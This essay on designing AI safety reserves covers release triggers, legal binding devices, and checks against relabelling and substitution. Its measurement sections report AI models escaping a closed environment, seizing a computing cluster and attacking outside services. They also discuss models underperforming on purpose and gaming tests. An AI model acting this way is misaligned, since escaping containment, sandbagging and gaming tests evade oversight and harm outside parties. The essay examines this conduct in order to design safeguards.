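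Measurements with unrelated errors are hard to find. Two tests built from similar questions will often be wrong together, so the second measurement should be of a different kind, such as how much research a company hands over to AI.

### Ebola, floods and bank capital

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, launched in 2017 to get money to poor countries early in an outbreak, had a trigger that almost anyone could check. In return for high interest, investors agreed to lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met a list of conditions. The insurance could pay out up to $425 million.

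For Ebola, the insurance would pay only if at least 250 people died, including at least 20 in a second country. The epidemic that began in eastern Congo in August 2018 killed 2,287 people, but only a handful of them died in neighbouring Uganda, so the insurance paid nothing. Congo did get about $60 million from a separate cash fund whose managers had more discretion.

COVID-19 did trigger the insurance, but late. The rules required that 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began, that a minimum number of people had died, and that cases were still growing. The World Health Organization declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, and the World Bank announced the payout on 17 April. The $195.84 million went to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. An outside firm had checked the conditions against published data, which made the result hard to manipulate. But countries needed the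 money to stop the disease from spreading, and the trigger depended on how far it had already spread.

In Bangladesh the same year, the United Nations used forecasts instead. Its emergency fund had agreed on two triggers for floods on the Jamuna River. In early July a longer-range forecast showed that a severe flood was likely, and aid agencies began to prepare. About a week later a shorter-range forecast confirmed it, and the fund released $5.2 million. The World Food Programme used part of this money to send about 23,400 households 4,500 taka (roughly $53) each.

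*Anticipatory cash transfers in climate disaster response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared these households with similar ones that had received nothing. During the flood, the households with the cash were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating. Three months later they were eating better and had lost fewer assets. This was not a randomised trial, and since the other households got no money, the comparison is stronger evidence of the value of the cash than of the value of paying it early.

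Forecasters could test their thresholds against decades of river records, which nobody can do for an AI takeoff. But the two stages would still suit a safety reserve well. An early, unreliable signal set off cheap preparations, and the agencies paid only after a more reliable one.

Bank regulators use a formula only as a guide. Under international standards, they can make banks build up a *countercyclical capital buffer* while lending is booming, then release it in a crisis so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. The guide depends on how far the ratio of private debt to GDP is above its long-term trend. When this gap is between 2 and 10 percentage points, the suggested buffer, as a percentage of banks' risk-weighted assets, is

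buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8

The suggested buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 points, is 1.25 percent at 6 points, and stays at 2.5 percent above 10 points.

At the start of 2020 the UK's gap was negative, so the formula gave a buffer of zero. The Bank of England had nevertheless set a buffer of 1 percent and planned to raise it to 2 percent. On 11 March it cut the buffer to zero, which it said would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. Sweden cut its buffer from 2.5 percent to zero the same week. If the Bank of England had followed the formula, it would have had nothing to release. The formula is also a poor signal for when to release a buffer, because the ratio of debt to GDP can rise as GDP falls in a recession, just when banks need relief.

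Discretion did better than the formula here, but regulators elsewhere used the same discretion to build no buffer at all, and the United States had never set its buffer above zero. In March 2020 banks, borrowers and governments all wanted a release, so officials who acted quickly faced little resistance. By contrast, an AI company that releases chips to its safety team has to take them from someone who wants to keep them.

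### Dates and test scores

Because AI forecasts change so much, a date works best as a backstop. A schedule could release money when a measurement crosses its threshold or on 1 January 2029, whichever comes first. The foundation would then release the money even if it had chosen the trigger badly and the measurement never crossed the threshold.

Test scores track AI progress directly, but they can rise faster than a board can respond. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made of small interactive puzzles. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzles and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70 percent on the standard setup. A board that had set its trigger at 50 percent in March might reasonably have expected to wait years.

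A lower threshold would have given less warning than it seems. If the scores rose from 1 to 70 percent along a smooth S-shaped curve over those eight months, they went from 10 to 50 percent in about three months. A foundation whose board meets every quarter might have met once in that time.

The score also depended on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Whether a 90 percent trigger went off would therefore have depended on which setup the schedule named. The test also has a lot of basis risk, since a model that can solve unfamiliar puzzles can't necessarily do AI research or escape human control.

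An index that combines many tests has less of this problem. The AI Futures Project suggests one like the Epoch Capabilities Index that includes some private tests, which companies cannot prepare for, and perhaps gives more weight to dangerous abilities. It also thinks companies might train their models to do badly on purpose if high scores brought stricter rules. It thinks auditors could catch this by giving the model extra training on AI research tasks to see how well it can do, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of such training.

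Models may also underperform on tests without anyone at the company intending it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. A board can release money when a model scores high, but it shouldn't cancel a release just because the next model scores low.

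### AI that speeds up AI research

For a reserve meant for the takeoff period, the most relevant measurement is how much AI speeds up AI development. Companies have started to publish figures on this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's AI agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October.

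An average success rate depends on which tasks the company includes. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the software that runs finished models. With equal numbers of these two kinds of task, the average would be 52 percent. If three-quarters were monitoring tasks, it would be about 66 percent, even though the agents had not improved.

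Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that capability tests may not reflect how much of their research companies automate in practice. They propose other metrics, including the share of research spending that goes to capital. They also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. This comparison is a better guide to when a safety reserve is needed than speed alone, because the danger grows most when safety research falls behind.

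In the autumn of 2026, Google DeepMind made statements about its own progress that either side in a dispute over a trigger could have cited. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Yet in the same week Google's cofounder Sergey Brin spoke of Gemini models helping to create the next Gemini, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

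Six weeks later the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement (AI that helps develop better AI) had sped up the lab's progress, according to Mint's summary of the interview, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He gave no details of how Google uses it and credited much of the improvement to investments made six or seven months earlier (Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*).

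These statements can all be true, because AI can help to build a model without making the whole process much faster, and the lab may have changed between October and late November. But if a schedule released money "when a leading developer reports that AI is speeding up its research", grantees who wanted the money would cite the interview, and a board that wanted to keep it would cite the safety report, even though both came from Google DeepMind. The company also has a stake in both accounts, since Kavukcuoglu was explaining to a newspaper why it was catching up with its rivals, and the safety report dealt with whether its models were becoming dangerous.

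Numerical triggers would narrow the dispute without ending it. Google DeepMind's internal index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30 percent increase in the rate was not statistically significant. If a schedule had set its trigger at a 25 percent increase, the board would have released the money if it relied on the best estimate, but not if it required statistical significance. Requiring significance reduces false alarms, but a board may then need many more months of data, which is too long to wait in an 18-month takeoff.

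The lab also attributed the new model's above-trend score to more compute and investment, not to help from AI. A board would have to decide whether the cause matters. For a safety reserve, the cause probably matters less than the speed of improvement, because fast improvement leaves safety researchers less time whatever the reason.

Outside investigators can see more than the public. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, got detailed data on research at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its staff. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, but was very uncertain about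 this.

Much of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had continued at its old rate apart from one jump. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. A trigger that depends on public models could therefore go off months after one that includes internal models.

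But Anthropic could redact anything, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A foundation that used METR's estimate as its trigger would have to trust METR. That may be reasonable, since METR has been willing to criticise the company. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected in particular to a staff survey, because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions at all.

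Releasing money in steps would make the exact figure matter less. A foundation could release 10 percent of its reserve when METR's best estimate reaches 1.5 times the old rate, another 20 percent at 2 times, and the rest at 3 times. The October estimate would have triggered the first release and perhaps the second, so a dispute about whether progress had doubled would have affected 20 percent of the reserve instead of all of it.

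### Incidents and outside assessors

An incident is harder to dismiss than an estimate. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of the closed environment OpenAI was running them in. They took over one of its computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent working on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September, and that growth picked up significantly after it responded to the incident. No published schedule required OpenAI to react this way, but a schedule could make the same reaction automatic.

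The weakness of incident-based triggers is that harm comes before the release. Safety researchers can learn from an AI's failed escape, but after a catastrophe there may be nobody able to use the reserve.

Rewards and penalties also affect what people report. If the product team lost chips after every serious incident, its managers would be tempted to classify incidents as minor, while a safety team that gained chips would be tempted to classify them as serious. The number of reported incidents also rises when a company gets better at detecting them, so a company that found twice as many after installing better monitoring would look more dangerous than a careless rival that found none.

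Outsiders may never hear about an incident. IFP points out that neither of the main state laws on AI safety, in California and New York, would have required OpenAI to disclose what happened in July. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress that month, would require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours. If those reports go only to the government, a foundation could not use them as a trigger unless officials confirmed receiving one.

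Independent assessors could combine all this evidence. The AI Futures Project's proposed risk limit relies on such assessors and would use a weighted average of their estimates. But one assessor can easily move an average. Suppose five assessors put the monthly risk from a company at 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 percent, and a release follows when the combined figure reaches 1 percent. The average is 1.22, so the release goes ahead. If the company persuades the most worried assessor to write 0 instead, the average falls to 0.92 and the release stops. The median, or middle estimate, falls only from 1.3 to 1.1, so the release would still go ahead. However, using the median also means ignoring a lone assessor who has correctly noticed something the other four missed.

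### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

AI companies already use triggers, though not for releasing reserves. An *if-then* threshold commits a company to a response if its models reach a certain level of ability, usually protecting the model from theft or restricting what users can do with it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in the policies of 9 of 12 companies as of December 2025. Eight of the 12 had conditions for halting development, although some of these policies have since changed. METR's list of common elements includes no release of money or compute for safety research.

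Most of the thresholds leave a lot to judgement. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological risk if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible, and xAI describes numerical thresholds that it "may utilize". Bengio and colleagues observe that, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, these policies typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

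Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added stronger safeguards as a precaution when they could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some had models that set off early warnings, and others could not rule out that further tests would show a model had crossed the line. Google also added new protections to Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, because it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching its thresholds for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

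In these cases, doubt alone triggered the response. A company that responds to doubt will catch more real cases than one that waits for proof, but it will also have more false alarms. Developers could accept the false alarms because extra filters and security are affordable. Anthropic's commitment to pause, by contrast, would have been very expensive to carry out, and the company dropped it. A reserve could likewise let doubt trigger its first small release, which would go ahead unless an independent evaluator could rule out that the takeoff period had begun.

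A trigger that releases resources when evaluators cannot rule out a danger stays on permanently once models pass every available test, whether or not the danger has grown. A schedule that uses this trigger therefore needs new tests to replace the old ones, or a limit on how much it releases on doubt alone.

As tests become less conclusive, companies rely more on their overall judgement of what many test results mean together. In thezvi's view, this works if a company has a strong safety culture and keeps to the spirit of its rules, and fails completely otherwise. Companies also control the rules, and Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. A foundation that ties its release to a company's threshold should name the version it means, or the company could change the foundation's trigger by editing its own policy.

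### What happens after the threshold?

IFP proposes that the US government help plan thresholds for the whole industry. The government and companies would specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and at what point. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff away from that research. The company could use that compute and staff to make AI models safer, help society withstand AI's effects, or serve customers and build new applications.

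An advantage of trigger-based plans is that people who disagree about the future could agree on one now. Someone who thinks AI will never automate most AI research can accept a strict response to that event because they don't expect it to happen, while someone who expects it next year gets a response that is ready in time. This only works while both sides are uncertain or confidently disagree. Once a threshold is close, the people who stand to lose chips will want to move it.

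A federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would write the guidelines with advice from companies and outside evaluators. They would cover how much human oversight automated research needs and how to divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. They would also cover how to move researchers and compute while keeping the companies commercially viable.

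But IFP does not ask the government or companies to commit to the guidelines. It writes that they needn't be followed to the letter and that their main value is in making people plan for an explosion in capabilities. Crossing a threshold would "trigger consideration" of moving resources. This would work much like the banks' capital buffer, where officials use a measurement to know when to consider a release but still make the decision themselves. Bank regulators managed that well in March 2020, when banks themselves wanted the release. An AI company that stood to lose research compute would use the time officials spent deciding to argue against the move.

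The choice of destinations is a bigger problem for anyone who cares mainly about safety research. Suppose a company that starts with the usual 5 percent share for safety in Gan's model crosses a threshold and moves 20 percentage points from capability research to customers. It would have done what IFP asks, slowed its own progress and earned more money, but its safety team would still have 5 percent. A schedule for a safety reserve has to specify both what triggers a release and how much of the release must go to safety work.

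## How can a schedule be made hard to break but possible to correct?

Even if a board writes clear triggers and amounts into a schedule, it can delete them at its next meeting unless it has given someone else the power to object. The table lists eight ways to bind the holder of a reserve, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest by how they usually work in the United States. The order is only rough because state laws differ and a carefully written contract can protect money better than a carelessly written trust.

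| Device | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it | In a bankruptcy or takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Usually nobody | Whoever made it | Creditors and new owners can ignore it |
| Board resolution | Usually nobody outside the company | The same board | A new board can repeal it |
| Charter provision | Shareholders, in court | The board and enough shareholders | Creditors still come first, and a buyer with enough votes can amend it |
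| Contract with an outside party | The other party | Both parties together | A buyer of the whole company usually inherits it, but a bankrupt company can often drop it and owe damages |
| Prepaid compute | The buyer | Buyer and supplier together | If the supplier fails, the buyer queues with other creditors; if the buyer fails, its creditors may sell the hours |
| Restricted gift to a charity | The state attorney general, sometimes the donor | A court, sometimes with the donor's consent | The money usually stays tied to its purpose |
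| Irrevocable trust | The attorney general or an enforcer named in the trust | A court, within limits | The money stays outside the company's assets, unless the transfer cheated creditors |
| Statute | A regulator or the courts | A later legislature | It binds new owners too |

### Promises, charters and contracts

OpenAI's compute pledge and Anthropic's pause commitment were promises that nobody outside the companies could enforce. A company's charter is harder to change, but it may not require much. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes this as "legal latitude" for the board, which allows directors to spend on safety but doesn't require them to. To protect a reserve, a charter would have to state how much the company must spend and make that clause harder to amend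 than the rest.

Anthropic has protected other clauses this way. An earlier version of its charter required approval from a special shareholder majority and at least 75 percent of the board to change the terms on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects directors, according to ailabwatch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Under the structure in Anthropic's revised prospectus, the trust will be able to elect most of the board, but the seven founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*).

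This structure protects the company from outsiders better than from insiders. It could make an unwanted merger more difficult, according to the prospectus as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Once most of the founders have left, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace them all in one election (The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*). But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the same voters could amend a clause reserving chips for safety, the clause would be least protected from the people who want the chips now.

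A contract can give an outside party the right to sue if it is broken. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which requires its nonprofit to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the company's control or mission. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

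The California agreement also requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, AI models and other help it reasonably needs for its mission. The nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable, and the company cannot end the arrangement alone. On paper, this gives the nonprofit a stronger claim on resources than the Superalignment team ever had.

Its weaknesses are that the agreement names no amount and that the nonprofit would be making its demands of a company run by nearly the same directors. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board, but it had not named one by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy campaign critical of the restructuring. The campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the detailed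 contract on resources is not public. The campaign did find that the nonprofit's safety committee had formally delayed two model releases, so at least one of the agreement's powers has been of some use.

Prepaying for compute keeps the temptation to break the schedule from arising. Suppose a foundation pays a cloud company now for $1 billion of chip-hours in 2028, which only named safety organisations may use. An AI developer's managers can't divert the hours because the developer never controls them, and the foundation can't hoard them because they expire. But if the critical period comes in 2027 or 2030, the hours will be available at the wrong time, and if the cloud company goes bankrupt, the foundation may recover little.

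### Gifts and trusts

With a restricted gift, a charity owns the money but may use it only for the donor's purpose. The charity cannot change that purpose by itself, but a court usually can if the purpose becomes impossible or wasteful to carry out. This helps if "AI safety" means something different in ten years.

An irrevocable trust puts the money under trustees, and the donor can't take it back. Ordinary trusts have beneficiaries who can complain to a court. A safety reserve might instead use a *purpose trust*, which trustees manage for an aim rather than for beneficiaries. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), although it holds voting power rather than research money. Since the reserve's future grantees may not exist yet, the trust document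 should name someone who can sue on behalf of the purpose.

A statute can bind every company at once, but a parliament can easily undo it, as Ireland and France showed. A statute works better when it also moves the money out of the holder's reach, as US law does for nuclear plants.

### Money locked up for closing nuclear plants

A nuclear plant earns nothing after it closes, yet its owner must still pay to clean up the site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore requires owners to show in advance that the money will be available, for example by setting up a trust fund.

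NRC's *§ 50.75 Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning* sets the minimum. For the largest pressurised-water reactors it is $105 million in 1986 dollars, which owners must update every year by at least

0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B

where L, E and B measure how far the costs of labour, energy and burying waste have risen. If labour had tripled in price, energy had doubled and burial cost ten times as much, the factor would be 4.41 and the minimum about $463 million. An AI safety fund could use the same idea, with researchers' salaries and the price of a chip-hour in place of L, E and B.

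The money must be held in an account separate from the owner's assets and outside its administrative control. If the owner is not a regulated utility, the fund also may not buy securities of the owner or other nuclear plant operators, and its indirect holdings in such firms, through index funds and the like, may not exceed 10 percent. A safety reserve made up of Anthropic shares would not meet that standard. The nuclear rule gives up some possible gains so that the fund doesn't collapse along with the business whose cleanup it is meant to pay for.

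eCFR's *§ 50.82 Termination of license* sets out the steps for withdrawals. An owner may first use 3 percent of the minimum, about $14 million in this example, for planning. After the plant has closed for good and the NRC has had the owner's plan for 90 days, the owner may use another 20 percent, about $93 million. To spend more, it must submit a cost estimate for that site. No withdrawal may leave too little to keep the reactor in safe storage if something goes wrong. The owner reports its spending every year and must make up any shortfall.

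For most other payments, the trustee must give the NRC 30 working days' notice, and the payment can go ahead unless the NRC objects. The same applies to amendments to the trusts of non-utility owners. A slow regulator therefore does not block a sensible change by accident. The NRC used to set such conditions case by case when plants changed hands, but in 1999 the commissioners told their staff to write a general rule, to make it more certain that the money would be available for its intended purpose (NRC (2002)). During a merger, owners must report on their funds every year instead of every two years.

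Owners can also use a guarantee from a bank or insurer. If the guarantor cancels and the owner does not find an acceptable replacement within 30 days, the guarantor must automatically pay the full amount into the trust. An AI company could back a promise of compute in the same way, with a bank paying an independent safety fund if the company failed to deliver the chips.

These trusts prevent diversion much better than they prevent delay. Owners have up to 60 years after a plant closes to finish decommissioning it. Waiting can make sense for a reactor because its radioactivity decays, but an AI safety fund that waited 60 years would have failed. Nuclear regulators also have a trigger that is easier to apply, since nobody can seriously dispute that a plant has shut down.

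### Breaking a rule at a known price

If a schedule is too hard to break, nobody will agree to it. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) points out that stronger commitments carry heavier penalties when broken, a key reason policymakers avoid them. An AI company may refuse to guarantee safety researchers 20 percent of its chips forever, but make the same promise if it knows the penalty for withdrawing.

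Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) shows why such an exit can improve the rule. In Lohmann's model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This keeps inflation low on average, but the banker does too little when the economy collapses. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, though using it would harm the government too. After a small shock, that harm would outweigh the benefit of dismissal, so the banker carries on as before. After an extreme shock, the government would be better off dismissing the banker, who therefore gives in to its demands to avoid dismissal.

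We can use the earlier compute example to work out the price. The ideal safety share averages 20 percent, with a standard deviation of 8 points. If pressure makes the manager want 8 points less than the ideal, a fixed share of 20 percent and complete discretion do equally badly, each with a loss of 64.

The manager could instead be allowed to depart from the fixed share of 20 percent by accepting a penalty. If the ideal share this quarter is x percent, the manager wants x − 8 and gains (28 − x)², before any penalty, by choosing it. The company's loss becomes 64 instead of (x − 20)², so a departure helps the company only when x is below 12 or above 28. The manager's gain is 16² = 256 when x is 12 and zero when x is 28. The penalty should therefore be 256 for a cut and zero for an increase.

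With those prices, the manager cuts the share in about one of every six quarters, raises it in about one of every six, and otherwise leaves it alone. The average loss falls from 64 to about 33, not counting the price paid. If the payments destroyed resources, the total loss would be about 74, which is worse than having no escape clause. A company that breaks its schedule should therefore pay an independent safety fund, so that the payment hurts the company without being wasted.

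Nobody knows how large the penalty for breaking the schedule should be, and the right amount changes over time. A $50 million penalty might restrain a small company but not one that expects to earn billions from a launch. It would be safer to set the penalty as a percentage of the reserve or of the company's revenue.

### Which procedures stop which failure?

A schedule can also make changes difficult through the procedure for approving them.

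| Procedure | Effect on diversion | Effect on hoarding |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority | Prevents it if enough voters have no use for the money | Can make it worse, because a few cautious members can block a faster release |
| Waiting period | Outlasts short temptations, such as a product launch | Makes it worse if it also applies to releases |
| Published reasons | Give outsiders evidence but stop nothing | Help if the board must also explain why it did not spend |
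| Outside consent | Prevents it if the outsider is independent | Does little, because a veto cannot make anyone spend |
| Automatic expiry | Invites it if the rule expires and leaves the money free | Prevents it if the holder loses money it has not spent |

Most legal protections are vetoes, which are good at stopping payments but can't force them. A board can therefore hoard money for years without proposing anything for a regulator to veto. The remedy is to make payment the default, so that money leaves the fund on a set day unless somebody acts to stop it.

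A waiting period for changing the schedule has to be short compared with the emergency. A 90-day amendment process would take up a sixth of an 18-month takeoff and all of a three-month one. Even a 21-day notice period, as in OpenAI's agreement with California, can take longer in practice, because it does not start until the attorney general has a complete notice. A long wait is useful before a cut, though, because a manager who wants the safety team's chips for a launch in three weeks gains nothing from permission to take them in three months.

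This suggests one-way flexibility, where the holder can speed up releases quickly but can cut or redirect them only slowly. The compute example is a version of this, since increases are free and cuts are expensive.

One-way rules can backfire if every increase is permanent. A research director who can never take chips back from the safety team may refuse to lend it any during a bad week, so temporary increases should end on a stated date and return the team's share to its old minimum. Frightened trustees may also spend all the money too early, so the schedule should limit how much they can speed up spending before a trigger has been met.

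### A sample schedule for $10 billion

Suppose a donor puts $10 billion into an irrevocable trust on 1 January 2027. It has seven trustees, and an independent panel with no claim on the money. The terms could be:

1. **Purpose.** The money may pay only for work that makes AI systems less likely to cause a catastrophe. Only a court can change this.
2. **Annual minimum.** Every January, the trustees pay grantees at least 7 percent of the fund's value, and at least 90 percent of the previous January's payment. Money moved to another fund does not count.
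3. **Small release.** If either of two named measurements crosses its threshold, the trustees pay out another 10 percent of what remains within 60 days. This can happen at most twice a year.
4. **Full release.** If both measurements have crossed, the trustees pay out everything that remains in 12 equal monthly payments, the first within 30 days.
5. **Speeding up.** Any four trustees can increase a payment or make it earlier. Before a full release, these extra payments may not exceed a quarter of the fund in a year.
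6. **Escape clause.** Any five trustees can suspend payments for 90 days if they publish their reasons and give 1 percent of the fund to a safety charity that they do not control. Another suspension within a year needs the panel's consent. During a suspension, the panel can cancel a release if it finds that a measurement was wrong.
7. **Review.** The trustees and the panel review the thresholds every six months and the whole schedule on 1 January 2029. Changes that delay payments need the panel's consent and take effect after 90 days. If the two groups have not agreed on a new schedule by 1 July 2029, the trustees pay out the rest over two years.

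The first annual payment is $700 million, which leaves $9.3 billion. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the investments earn nothing unless stated.

If a market crash halves the value of the fund's shares during 2027, the fund will be worth $4.65 billion the next January. Seven percent of that would be about $326 million, but the 90 percent rule would raise the payment to $630 million, so grantees would lose a tenth of their funding instead of more than half. The trustees could suspend the payment for only three months, and they would have to give away $46.5 million to do so. At the new share price, the fund could keep making payments on this pattern for about 12 years, much longer than the schedule lasts.

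If the donor had adopted the nuclear industry's 10 percent limit for AI shares, and the rest of the fund had held its value, the same crash would have cost the fund 5 percent. But the fund would also have missed most of the gain if AI shares had soared, which is when it might need the money most.

In a false-alarm scenario, a faulty test pushes one measurement past its threshold in March 2027. The trustees release $930 million, leaving $8.37 billion, or 90 percent of the reserve. Grantees may have to spend the extra money in a hurry, but it still pays for safety work.

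It would be worse if both measurements were wrong at once, because the trustees would then start paying out $775 million a month. If they discovered the error after two payments, they would have $7.75 billion left. They could suspend the release for $77.5 million, much less than the $2.3 billion due over the next three months. Once the panel confirmed the error and cancelled the release, the fund would still have about 82 percent of what it held before the alarm.

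**A sudden jump in capability.** In September 2027, a new model pushes both measurements past their thresholds. The trustees pay out the $9.3 billion within about a year, months before an 18-month takeoff would end. If AI shares are rising fast, the trustees may want to keep them, and 1 percent of the fund is a low price for doing so. But they can delay the payments by only 90 days without the panel's consent, so the last payment would still arrive before the takeoff ended.

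If a takeoff lasted six months, payments of $775 million a month would release only half of the money before it ended. Four trustees could release all of it by doubling the payments immediately. If speeding up also took 90 days, they would make three payments at the old rate and three at the doubled rate, leaving $2.3 billion unreleased when the takeoff ended.

The measurements could also miss the jump, perhaps because a company kept its best model secret. The trustees could still release up to a quarter of the fund, about $2.3 billion, on their own judgement, without having to prove that a takeoff had begun.

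Grantees would struggle to use the money at that speed, since doubled payments would come to $1.55 billion a month. The trustees could prepare by using some of the annual payments to buy compute for later delivery, before every AI company is trying to buy the same chips.

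## How can outsiders check that a release reached safety work?

Even if trustees pay out a reserve on time and the recipient company or charity spends it as the terms require, the amount of safety work may not increase. The recipient can record capability research as safety research (*relabelling*). It can also cut its ordinary safety budget as the reserve pays out (*substitution*).

Suppose a company uses 6 percent of its compute for work that is clearly about safety and another 4 percent for projects that serve safety and capabilities equally. It reports 6 percent if it counts the mixed projects as capability research, as Anthropic did for its July figure, and 10 percent if it counts them as safety. It can therefore meet a new minimum of 10 percent by reclassifying the mixed projects, without moving any compute to safety work.

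As an example of substitution, suppose the company spends $300 million a year on safety and an outside reserve starts to pay it another $200 million. The total should rise to $500 million, but if the company cuts its own spending to $150 million, the total rises only to $350 million. An auditor who checked every receipt for the reserve's $200 million would find that it paid for real safety research, even though total safety spending rose by only $50 million.

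### What states did with tobacco money

In 1998, the largest US tobacco companies settled lawsuits with 46 states over the cost of treating smokers. They agreed to pay the states every year forever, an estimated $206 billion in the first 25 years. The settlement did not restrict how states spent the money, although many health advocates wanted more of it to go to preventing smoking.

According to *Tobacco Settlement* (2007), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, states allocated about $56 billion in settlement money between fiscal years 2000 and 2005, including money borrowed against future payments. Only 3.5 percent went to tobacco control, while 22.9 percent, or $12.8 billion, filled gaps in state budgets. The share for budget gaps reached 44 percent in 2004 and fell to 4 percent in 2005.

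These figures show where unrestricted money went, but they don't prove that states cut existing tobacco programmes. GAO's *Tobacco Settlement* (2001) describes how 16 states tried to guard against such cuts by passing laws that required settlement money to add to existing state funding instead of replacing it. The laws covered only money in dedicated funds, which received about 35 percent of all states' payments in 2001. Most states that put settlement money in their general funds could not tell GAO what it had paid for.

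Substitution is easier to rule out when there is little existing spending to replace. Maryland had spent about $1.8 million of state money on tobacco control before the settlement, then added $18.1 million of settlement money in 2001. Even if the state had cancelled all its earlier spending, at least $16.3 million would have been extra. Similarly, a reserve that pays for a new kind of safety research would be easier to check than one that supports an established safety team.

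Opioid settlements provide a more recent, direct example of substitution. Drug companies are paying state and local governments more than $50 billion to settle lawsuits over opioids. In its proposed budget for fiscal year 2027, Washington, D.C., planned to spend at least $5.5 million of its share on addiction treatment centres it had previously funded from its general budget, according to KFF Health News' *Payback*. The centres would get settlement money, but total spending on treatment would stay flat.

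Most opioid settlements require governments to spend at least 85 percent of the money on the opioid crisis, and 13 states explicitly restrict using it to replace existing funding. But KFF Health News found lax oversight. It reports that the settlements leave enforcement to the companies that paid, and that legal experts doubt those companies monitor the spending. A donor to an AI safety reserve may also lose interest after giving the money, so the terms should name an enforcer who has a reason to keep checking.

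### What outsiders can see of compute

The total amount of compute is the easiest thing to check. Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors with access to data centres could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Chan and colleagues say companies probably track their chip use closely to manage costs. But in 2024, many leading developers stopped disclosing how much compute their main training runs used.

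A verifier can use *compute accounting* to check for a large training run. The data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier repeats some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator must then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If a forbidden run needs 2 million, the operator must account for more than 5.2 million.

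Researchers can also distinguish training from *inference* (running a finished model). Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it. Unlike the chip's own readings, the probe's measurements don't pass through software that the operator controls.

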